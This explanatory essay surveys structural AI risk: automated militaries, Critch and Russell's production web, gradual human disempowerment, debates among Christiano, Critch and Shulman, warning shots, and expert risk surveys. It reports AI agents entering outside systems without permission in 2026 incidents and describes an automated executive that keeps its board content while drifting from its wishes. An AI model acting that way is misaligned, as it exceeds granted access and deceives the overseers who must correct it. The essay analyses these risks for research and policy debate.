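Automated armed forces could meet all three conditions at once. A missile strike can't be undone the way an exchange can cancel a trade. People have prevented disaster in the past because they had time to doubt a machine's warning, and a system that launched automatically would remove that chance. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

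A pause also needs someone with the power to impose it. The exchange in Chicago could stop E-mini trading because everyone traded there under its rules. No one has that power over two hostile armies, so they would have to agree in advance on how their systems should stop, and each would have to believe that the other's systems would stop.

Slow disasters can leave people just as helpless. In Critch and Russell's story of automated firms that come to trade mainly with one another, people have years to act, but they fail to act because they cannot agree when things have gone too far. By the time they agree, they depend on the firms for food and water.

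## Could people lose control of the economy and the state through many small decisions?

People could lose control of the economy and the state over decades, rather than within minutes as in a flash crash or a false missile alarm. This could happen if companies, voters and officials hand one task after another to AI and each decision makes sense at the time. Nobody would have to seize power. People would still own the companies and elect the governments, but their choices would make less and less difference.

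### The production web

Andrew Critch told the best-known story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), and retold it with Stuart Russell in *TASRA*. Software companies start selling "management assistants" that read a firm's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon let the software run their staff directly, and firms that hold out fall behind. Another version does engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly everyone at the most automated firms, and the departing workers get generous payouts.

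The automated firms can close deals fastest with one another. Those in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing come to supply everything the others need, so the group could keep operating without anyone else. Goods become very cheap. In the 2021 version, the firms also stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the payment records they would normally audit. The firms are hard to bring a case against because competition law focuses mainly on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time people recognise the danger, they can no longer do without the firms, which go on to use up or ruin the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines do not.

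Critch and Russell reduce the story to an argument with four steps:

1. AI spreads because it helps the people who use it.
2. Competition pushes firms to hand control to AI so that they can work faster, and to deal with other automated firms because those respond faster.
3. People cannot agree on when to slow this down, or by how much.
4. Once the automated firms can supply one another with everything they need, neither production nor sales gives them a reason to protect people.

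The last step is the least familiar, because a company that harmed all its customers today would go out of business. Critch and Russell compare the production web to an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and seawater and sometimes poisons swimmers. They also mention ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and then have to protect the trees. These comparisons show that a self-sustaining process can do harm that nobody intends and that dependence can be hard to escape, but not that an industry could become self-sustaining. The fossil fuel industry, another of their examples, is hard to shut down partly because so many people still want what it sells.

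### Why it may not matter who goes first

Critch describes the pressure to automate as a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that leads to the same outcome no matter which people or machines carry out its steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. Different people may lead at different times, so it is also agent-agnostic. Critch adds that it can be easier to persuade the whole group to skip the restaurant than to persuade one person not to go with them.

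He wrote four versions of the production web to illustrate this.

| Version | How it starts | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Management first | Software replaces managers | Engineers follow, and the firms abandon banks for digital currencies |
| Engineering first | Software replaces engineers | A version that manages projects follows |
| Banks adapt | Software replaces managers | Banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules relax them or lose business to countries with looser ones |
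| Online organisations | A company gives away bargaining software to promote its digital currency | Automated organisations make deals with almost every major company within 150 days, and build factories that build more factories in the second year |

All four scenarios end with people unable to survive. Critch argues that competition offsets any one firm's choices, much as a thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature when someone opens a window. A firm that keeps its human managers loses customers to one that does not, and the industry ends up automated anyway. Making one company's AI safer would therefore achieve little unless something also reduced the pressure to compete, and Critch thinks both are probably necessary.

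The four versions explain the idea well but are not evidence that the process is robust, because Critch chose how each one ends. A group sometimes changes course when one member discovers a problem. A better test would be to look for changes that would stop the process. In the version where the banks adapt, strict countries relax their rules because firms can move to lenient ones. An agreement between the few largest economies might be enough to prevent that.

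### Why do institutions serve people now?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to culture and the state. They make six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought.
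3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them drift together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

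Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit alignment, which is influence people exert deliberately, from implicit alignment, which is influence they have because they are needed. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas all want to earn money, and the customer has money because somebody needs the customer's work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Because people supply most of the demand and much of the work, the economy produces what they want without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment may matter more than elections and boycotts, and that it is hard to appreciate because no society has ever been without it.

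Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. They have to educate their citizens to get a skilled workforce, and on one account this education helped bring democracy to South Korea and Taiwan two generations later. To suppress a protest, they need police or soldiers who will obey. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. The soldiers' reasons for refusing would not have applied to autonomous weapons.

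Culture depends on people because ideas have needed human minds to spread. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, shrank from thousands of members to a handful. An idea that AI systems could repeat to one another could survive even if its human followers died out. Kulveit and colleagues see an early, mostly harmless sign of this in "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and another company's later model would imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

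### Richer but less powerful

People could lose influence while their lives improve. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer from investments or state payments, while AI makes most economic decisions | AI-run firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials |
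| Culture | Human art flourishes, but AI makes and selects most of what people see | Culture changes too fast for people to follow, or manipulates them |
| State | Services improve and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to advise them and draft the laws | The government treats people as a security risk and imposes rules that nobody can follow without AI |

"Gradual Disempowerment" illustrates relative disempowerment with Indigenous artists in North America, who have better tools and wider audiences than ever but live in countries where other cultures dominate. It illustrates absolute disempowerment by comparing people to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend for food and shelter on systems they cannot understand or influence. The paper presents absolute disempowerment as a more extreme possibility and does not argue that one kind must lead to the other.

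People might get no warning from their wages. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. One possible explanation is that cheap machine help makes workers more productive while many tasks still need a person, but once few such tasks are left, too many workers compete for them. The early rise makes the theory harder to test, because rising wages would fit both gradual disempowerment and an ordinary technological boom.

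### How the economy, culture and the state could weaken one another

If companies stopped serving people, voters could ask the government to step in, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can also influence the government and the public in ways that work against people. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to shape both laws and public attitudes to smoking. Automated companies would have more money for lobbying and advertising, and AI could help them spend it more effectively.

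A remedy for people's economic losses can also weaken their influence over the state. Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would quickly cut its income, so it has a reason to listen to workers. If the government instead taxes a few AI companies and pays every citizen an allowance, a strike costs it very little, and it can threaten to stop the allowance. People would be better off in the short run, but they would depend on the government to remain fair when it no longer needed them.

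Even if no company lobbied and no remedy backfired, people would still have different reasons to automate each system. Firms want lower costs, armed forces want to keep up with their rivals, and some people want an AI companion that is always patient. Expectations can speed this up. If students think AI will soon do a job, fewer will train for it, and employers will have more reason to automate it.

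### Selection and slow accumulation

According to Kulveit and colleagues, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that evolutionary pressure is likely to favour selfish species in general, probably including future AI systems, and that this may lead to human extinction. Natural selection requires only that things vary, are copied, and differ in how well they succeed. Developers already try many versions of a model, build on those that do well and drop the rest. But people do most of this selecting, and they can select for kindness, just as dog breeders have produced many animals gentler than wolves. Hendrycks's argument is strongest where competition leaves buyers little choice, or where they cannot tell a helpful system from one that only seems helpful.

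The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh divides existential risks from AI into decisive and accumulative ones. A decisive risk is a sudden disaster, such as a takeover. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms that gradually make society less resilient, until a shock it could have survived earlier causes a collapse. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), the harms in Kasirzadeh's main scenario include manipulation, surveillance, attacks on computer systems, economic instability and violations of people's rights. Her scenario ends in a breakdown, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* the economy might keep growing and public services might keep working.

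### Where would an aligned firm turn against its owners?

Soon after the 2021 post, Paul Christiano put a version of this question to Critch, using the example of an automated chief executive that tries to do what its shareholders want. It would compete as hard as any other, but it would still pay out the profits or spend them on whatever the shareholders cared about. If drinking water ran short, it would work as hard to secure water for them as other executives worked to build factories. This challenges the last step of Critch and Russell's argument, in which automated firms lose their reason to protect people. Even if a firm no longer needed human workers or customers, its owners' wishes would still give it that reason.

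Critch answered that the board would give up control gradually. At first, the automated executive meets regularly with the board to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the executive to work without them. Even if the executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement. Christiano replied that an executive that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board wants is a textbook case of misalignment.

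Christiano and Critch disagreed partly about what "aligned" means. Christiano would call the executive misaligned, while Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks each firm's AI could be aligned enough for its owners to keep using it. Small losses could then add up. If each of 10,000 decisions preserved 99.99% of what the owners cared about and the losses compounded, about 37% would be left. But losses compound only if nobody corrects them, so much depends on how much work it takes to check for them. If a few people could do it in a couple of days, a firm could probably keep checking, but if it took months, a firm that skipped the check would gain a large advantage.

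Christiano also thought that firms with no interest in human welfare would win very slowly. Suppose the average owner in an automated economy reinvests 99% of income, but one group reinvests less because it spends more on its own needs. If everyone earns the same return and wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the group would do as follows by the time the whole economy had grown 10,000-fold:

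| Share of income the group reinvests | Its share of the economy, compared with the start | Growth in its wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | 6,900-fold |
| 90% | 43% | 4,300-fold |
| 75% | 11% | 1,100-fold |
| 50% | 1% | 100-fold |

Christiano roughly estimated that the group's share would fall by about half in the 95% case, somewhat more than in this calculation. By either estimate, people who spent 5% of their income on themselves would keep much of their influence through an enormous expansion. Those who spent half would lose nearly all of it, though they would be about 100 times richer. If the price of land or food had risen 200-fold, they could buy less of it than before, so relative disempowerment could become absolute. The calculation also assumes that everyone's property is safe, but a war or confiscation could suddenly change the shares.

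Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run. He worried about the early years, when a small advantage in speed might decide which firms and countries others copied. He also expected automated firms to agree more easily on a simple goal, such as higher production, than on a complicated one, such as protecting human values. Christiano was not convinced, because competitors usually have little reason to help each other. For example, a US manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose out to one that sold them.

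### Can owners and voters keep control without working?

One objection to the claim that people will lose influence once institutions no longer need their labour is that many people already have power without working. A pensioner can vote and own shares, and shareholders routinely control managers who know far more about the business than they do. Honest AI advisers might help shareholders understand the business better than they do now. On this view, explicit alignment through votes and ownership could be enough even if implicit alignment disappears.

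Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. During the Industrial Revolution, England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs despite their strong starting position. The comparison only partly fits, because an aristocrat's wealth was tied up in land, whereas someone with shares in a broad investment fund automatically owns part of many successful new companies. Many aristocrats also stayed rich, and they lost power to other people rather than to AI. A more basic problem with relying on capital to keep power is that about four in ten American adults own no shares, even through a pension fund, so they would have to depend on their votes.

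Votes and property rights protect people only if officials and courts respect them. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live mainly on oil revenue. These states depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over many decades and found in 2011 that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway has been a democracy since long before it found oil. But it still taxes its workers and needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army, so it doesn't show what would happen to voters if the state did not need them at all, and neither does any other existing country.

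Carl Shulman, who also took part in the 2021 discussion, questioned whether people would fail to agree on slowing down. He argued that if AI systems were honest with the governments they served, they would warn leaders that unregulated competition was going to kill them. A handful of governments control most of the world's economic and military power, so they could negotiate, much as nuclear powers have so far avoided destroying one another. This argument is strong against a scenario that ends in extinction, provided that leaders believe the warning, but weaker against relative disempowerment, where there is no obvious disaster to warn about. A finance minister who hears that citizens will probably have less influence in 20 years may still approve this year's plan to automate the tax office.

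### Would people stand by?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, published a broader critique in August 2026. He argues that gradual scenarios contain only positive feedback, in which each change makes the next more likely, while real societies also produce negative feedback, because people notice what is happening, organise and push back. He disputes the assumptions that people will fail to act together and that problems in the economy, culture and the state will reinforce one another without much opposition.

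People also act on what they expect to happen. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. A prediction about AI could instead prevent itself from coming true, if it frightened people into stopping the technology. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval set off by the mere expectation of very advanced AI.

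English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance to AI in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. He adds that many of the workers who now feel threatened are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise. He also doubts that AI would disempower people everywhere in the same way, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese government controls companies more tightly.

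This makes a smooth decline less likely, but it does not show that people would keep control. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect and that current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading. He also accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for years before any revolt, and that a government that suppressed one might end up stronger. An open conflict over AI might itself be a catastrophe.

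His criticism is also slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They discuss limiting AI ownership, taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight, but expect most of these measures to be stopgaps because companies and countries would gain so much by evading them. Australia's plan to regulate AI companies after the Medicare breach is a recent example of the negative feedback Jedlička describes, though it followed a visible incident with a known victim.

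Resistance may also work best early on. Hollywood's writers could put pressure on the studios by striking because the studios still needed them to write scripts. If AI could write the scripts, a strike would accomplish little. Soldiers who refuse orders and taxpayers who refuse to pay would likewise have little leverage if the state no longer needed them. Most ways people have forced institutions to change depended on those institutions needing them, and *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how AI could remove that need.

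### What can anyone measure now?

Labour's share of output is the most obvious measure to watch. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that it had been remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century. Other measures show more movement, including one for US private business that fell from about 63% in 2000 to about 57% in 2016, before today's language models existed. Economists have attributed the fall to globalisation, the market power of large firms and the way statisticians count the income of the self-employed. A further fall would therefore not prove that AI was responsible. Nor would it show who was making decisions, since people could earn less of their income from work and still control companies through their shares.

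Kulveit and colleagues also want to know what fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. These figures would test their claim much more directly, but ordinary accounts do not contain them. A company's books record how much it paid a supplier, but not whether a manager or a program chose it. Even a manager's signature would not show that a person made the decision if the manager approved every recommendation without reading it.

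The best data on how people defer to AI come from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto. They used an AI classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for those that could distort users' view of reality, lead them to judgements that did not reflect their values, or lead them to act against those values. Anthropic counts the potential for these effects as severe if the AI's role is so extensive that it fundamentally compromises the user's judgement.

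The Decoder reports that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort their value judgements and 1 in 6,000 to distort their actions. Milder forms appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Even at these low rates, 100 million conversations would include about 77,000 with severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. *Who's in Charge?* reports substantially higher rates when people discussed personal matters such as relationships.

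Some users do seem to have been harmed. Users who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement filed official documents, ended relationships, moved house or confronted people they thought were conspiring against them. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it because the words did not feel like their own. The researchers found no confirmed case of a user whose values had changed in this way. But they could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm during the same conversation, and someone whose values have changed may not see the change as harmful.

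These numbers are uncertain. The classifier agreed with human reviewers more than 95% of the time, which is good for common events, but its estimates for rare ones could still be far off. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,300, false alarms alone could account for the reported rate of severe belief distortion. The study also did not compare Claude with human advisers, such as friends, who sometimes encourage a paranoid theory or dictate a text message that the sender comes to regret.

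Even perfectly accurate figures would fall far short of establishing the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study is about whether a conversation could weaken one person's judgement, while the paper by Kulveit and colleagues is about whether institutions will still need people and respond to them. Either problem could occur without the other. Millions of people could rely too much on chatbots for advice about their relationships while their governments still depended on their taxes and votes. Or companies could automate their purchasing, hiring and investment while every user still thought clearly and independently. That automation would not increase the number of distorted conversations, because nobody would be talking to the AI.

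## What decides whether these pressures end in catastrophe, and how likely is it?

Nobody can yet measure how much influence people have lost to AI, so nobody can say how close a catastrophe is. But the race models, the experiments and the accidents of 2026 suggest that seven conditions affect whether one happens.

| Condition | The danger is lower if | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How close rivals are | The leader has time to spare for safety | A few months often separate the leading American companies, according to Amodei |
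| How much safety costs | Careful firms can keep up | OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, but nobody knows what a long pause would cost |
| Who bears the loss | Those who take the risk pay for the harm | Lawsuits have begun, but shareholders can lose no more than their company is worth |
| Whether people see the danger in time | Someone raises the alarm before the damage spreads | OpenAI took 11 days to notice agents online in July and 15 minutes in September, but slow harms are largely unmeasured |
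| Whether people can undo the harm | Courts, engineers or exchanges can reverse it | An exchange can cancel trades, but nobody can take back a missile strike |
| How fast capabilities grow | Institutions have time to learn | Developers replace their main models every few months, and AI increasingly helps to build the next one |
| How well single systems are aligned | Fewer faults can spread or combine | Several companies' models entered outside systems without permission |

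Better alignment does not always lower the danger. If an AI system fails half as often, but people therefore trust it with four times as many decisions, they will see twice as many failures. Alignment also does nothing to stop price-fixing or an arms race, because in both cases each system does what its owner wants. A long lead over rivals also has a drawback, because it gives one company or country a great deal of power.

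The cost of safety may be the hardest condition to assess. A developer can measure how much computing power its monitoring uses, but not how many customers it would lose during a pause longer than any company has tried. In the two-firm race, the cost of safety strongly affected when caution benefited a firm.

### Why small disagreements matter so much

Suppose a disaster requires five conditions: rivals stay close, precautions slow a company down, most of the loss falls on other people, nobody recognises the danger in time, and the harm is permanent. If the conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If each has an 80% chance, the result is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Two people who disagree only moderately about each condition could therefore differ tenfold about the risk of disaster.

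Multiplying can mislead when the conditions are correlated. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance slowly or quickly, and each of the five conditions has a 20% chance if progress is slow and an 80% chance if it is fast. Each then has a 50% chance on average, and multiplying those averages gives 3% again. But the chance of all five is about 16%, nearly all of it from the fast case, where every condition is more likely.

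Conditions can also offset one another. If close competition leads a company to skip a safety test and cause a visible accident, people may recognise the wider danger sooner, and lawsuits may make companies bear more of the loss. Simply multiplying the probabilities of the conditions would then overstate the risk.

Other routes could also lead to disaster. Two automated armies could start a war without any close competition between AI companies, and people could lose influence gradually even if they saw it happening. If four independent routes each had a 3% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one would do so is about 11%.

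The result also depends on how many steps a forecaster divides a route into. "Nobody recognises the danger in time" could be split into "no engineer notices", "no manager listens" and "no regulator steps in". A forecaster who gave each of these a 50% chance would get a probability of disaster a quarter as high as one who gave 50% to the original statement, even though both describe the same events.

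The calculation is more useful for deciding what to work on. If the five conditions are independent, halving the chance of any one halves the chance of a disaster by that route, so it makes sense to start with whichever is easiest to change.

### Can control stay half lost?

People might lose only part of their control over the future, but it is unclear whether a society could stay in that state. Carl Shulman argued in the comments on *What failure looks like* that it probably could not. He wrote that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI, and would together reverse most of the harm from things like Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If they had already lost the power to reverse such harm, he expected them to go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

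Christiano had said earlier in the same discussion that he concentrated on the period in between, "where I think the action is", because it contained the last moments when people could still have prevented disaster. By the time robot armies were killing everyone, he argued, it would be far too late. He accepted that this period might look very short to an onlooker. He wrote that if a civilisation had surrounded the sun with solar collectors by 2050, it was not clear that anyone would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049.

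Both could be right. A short period can determine everything that follows, like the last few seconds in which a driver could still brake to avoid a crash.

Christiano and Shulman differed more over what a failure would look like. Christiano's median expectation was that people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he expected them to have come close. They would have prevented the most obvious failures for a long time, such as AI systems killing people or tampering with cameras, and would have AI that helped defend them against other AI. Video of the world would still look fine after things had gone wrong, because the problems would lie in facts too complicated for people to understand. Shulman's argument implies that such near misses are unlikely, because he would expect people with AI that good to fix the remaining problems.

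Another commenter, SoerenMind, saw a gap in Shulman's argument. A partly aligned system might aim at the wrong thing when people asked it to improve alignment, as it might in any other task. This would matter less if people could check the system's proposals, but then supervising it would already have been fairly easy.

Shulman did allow for one lasting mixture, in which states taken over by AI systems could survive alongside states that kept theirs under human control. For instance, AI systems might take over the United States and China but not Japan.

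His argument is weaker for harms that come from competition, because people have to act together to reverse them. Suppose ten video apps all hold their users' attention by making them anxious, and every owner has well-aligned AI. The AI could show each owner how to make a healthier app, but the first to make one might lose users to the other nine. Better alignment alone would not solve this. The owners would need to agree on a rule for all ten apps, or a government would need to set one. AI might help with that, for example by checking that every owner complied.

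Zvi Mowshowitz commented in the same discussion that the problems in Part I of Christiano's essay were already happening, and had been quite bad before machine learning made them much worse. If so, a society can remain partly in control for a long time, which counts against Shulman's view. But until recently, nobody had AI that could help fix these problems, so the past is a limited guide.

### Would a smaller disaster come first?

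People might not start fixing these problems until something frightens them. A warning shot is a harmful event that prompts a response but is small enough to recover from. The 2010 flash crash was a warning shot for financial markets, and it led US regulators to introduce new trading pauses for when a share's price moves too fast.

The value of warning shots depends on how many it takes to make people act. Suppose each serious accident has a 10% chance of being a catastrophe and is otherwise a warning shot. If people fix the problem after one warning, the chance that a catastrophe comes first is 10%. If they need three warnings, the chance is 27%, and if they need ten, it is 65%.

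People can also learn the wrong lesson, as NASA's managers did when shuttles returned safely despite damaged seals. After a cyberattack by AI agents, one government may conclude that such agents are dangerous, and another that it lacks a useful weapon.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a fairly good warning shot, because it had an identifiable victim and did limited damage. Companies paused some of their work, and California sued OpenAI. But most of the restraint was voluntary, so companies could abandon it if a rival pulled ahead. A gradual loss of human influence might produce no such event.

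### Will slow adoption leave enough time?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail that ordinary institutions can cope with AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, and they present this as the median outcome, not a certainty.

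They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Methods can improve quickly, but the later stages are slow. Staff have to learn what a product gets wrong, managers have to reorganise work around it, and in fields such as medicine regulators have to approve it. Electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings and changed how they organised and trained their workers.

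Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help in an early warning. Because such errors are hard to find in advance, organisations have good reason to try AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones.

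Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control advanced AI without first solving alignment. Operators can audit a system, monitor it while it runs, limit its access to what a task requires, and make it stop automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. The two researchers expect businesses to do much of this on their own, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using. They predict that overseeing AI will make up a growing share of human work.

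Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies sometimes compete by cutting safety, but they see this as an old problem that regulators can solve by making companies pay for the harm. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and had the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media turned out differently, because harm from a feed is much harder to prove than harm from a car, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

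They do not expect the same kind of race between countries, because a country that adopts unsafe AI would suffer most of the accidents itself. They point out that there was an arms race in nuclear weapons but none in nuclear power. This reasoning doesn't apply to automated armies, and the essay explicitly excludes military AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the rate of AI adoption a key figure to watch, because regulators might not keep up if adoption were too fast. In August 2024, the date of their latest figures, about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

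By 2026, the economic side of their argument was holding up fairly well. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs. He noted that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. In Yascha Mounk's 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the main effects to take decades.

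But national employment figures are weak evidence of who controls a power grid or a bank's lending. Customers were buying a lot of AI, but sales don't measure how much of it they used for decisions that could do serious harm, which matters most for the argument about adoption.

The incidents of 2026 are a bigger problem for the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which holds that risks come mainly from deploying AI, not developing it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in one of OpenAI's internal tests, and the agent that entered the Australian Medicare website was doing internal research, so slow adoption by other organisations did not protect the victims. The essay's advice on control is better supported, because OpenAI responded with tighter isolation and more monitoring, both of which the essay recommends.

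Slow adoption by existing firms may also not be enough to slow the whole economy. A cautious firm may need ten years to reorganise, but a new firm built around AI from the start could take its customers before then. This is how the production web spreads in Critch and Russell's story. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can rely on control without alignment.

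Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on slow adoption to protect people from misuse because, as they wrote in May 2026, an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption" to do harm. They recommend building resilience to attacks, which is the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could help schools, hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their systems. They doubt that restricting the most advanced models would achieve much, because publicly available ones are at most a few months behind.

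They also admitted that the US government had done little to build this resilience, which they blamed partly on procedures and opportunities to block action that had accumulated over decades. This weakens the case that ordinary institutions will cope. Slow adoption may give institutions extra years, but that time will help only if they use it to build resilience.

In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that someone could accept their economic argument and reject their argument about safety. They added that if they were mistaken, they were more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) still expected human and organisational change to set the pace, but said that adapting to advanced AI would require "dramatic institutional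 change". They called resilience the most neglected defence.

### What do experts estimate?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in the largest recent attempt to compare the risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts judged how much harm each of 24 risks might do by late 2030, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

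On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as they were. Two of the five most severe risks each had an average severity of 3.49.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |

"Competitive dynamics" means the race between developers or states. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities, such as deception and weapons design, that could cause harm through misuse, misalignment or a fault.

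The experts also considered a future in which organisations and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Only five risks then stayed above 10%, and competitive dynamics was not one of them, but every risk stayed above 5%. This is encouraging only if those efforts happen, and a race is one of the main reasons to doubt that they will.

The confidence intervals reflect differences among the experts, not their accuracy. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies, and 10% as just a convenient level for comparison. Many of the experts work on AI risk, and people who already worry about it may be more likely to choose that work.

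The study also defines catastrophe broadly, as an outcome that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, and the United States recovered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to estimate.

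Combining the separate estimates requires knowing how much the risks overlap. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the same few events accounted for most of the estimates, the total might be little higher than the largest single estimate. The risks do overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and a race might have led its developer to release it too soon.

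The experts also judged who was most exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, explains that they based responsibility on who ought to act, who can act and who contributes to the harm. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought the most exposed sectors were information, finance and national security.

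This supports the view that much of the loss would fall on people who did not take the risk, though it is a judgement, not a measurement of costs. In dangerous industries, it is normal for the people at risk to differ from those responsible for preventing harm. Airline passengers, for example, depend on manufacturers and regulators to prevent crashes. MIT points out that other industries address this with compulsory standards, enforcement and legal liability, while comparable measures for AI are new or missing.

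In a 2021 survey, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely various scenarios were to have been the cause. One scenario came from Part I of Christiano's essay, and another was war made worse by AI. Respondents disagreed widely, and no scenario stood out as the main danger. The survey records what specialists thought before today's chatbots, but because it assumed a catastrophe, it could not show how likely any of these scenarios was to happen.

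Saeri and colleagues also cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century. The median estimate was roughly 3% among AI experts and about 0.4% among superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting other events. The two groups remained far apart after debating the question at length.

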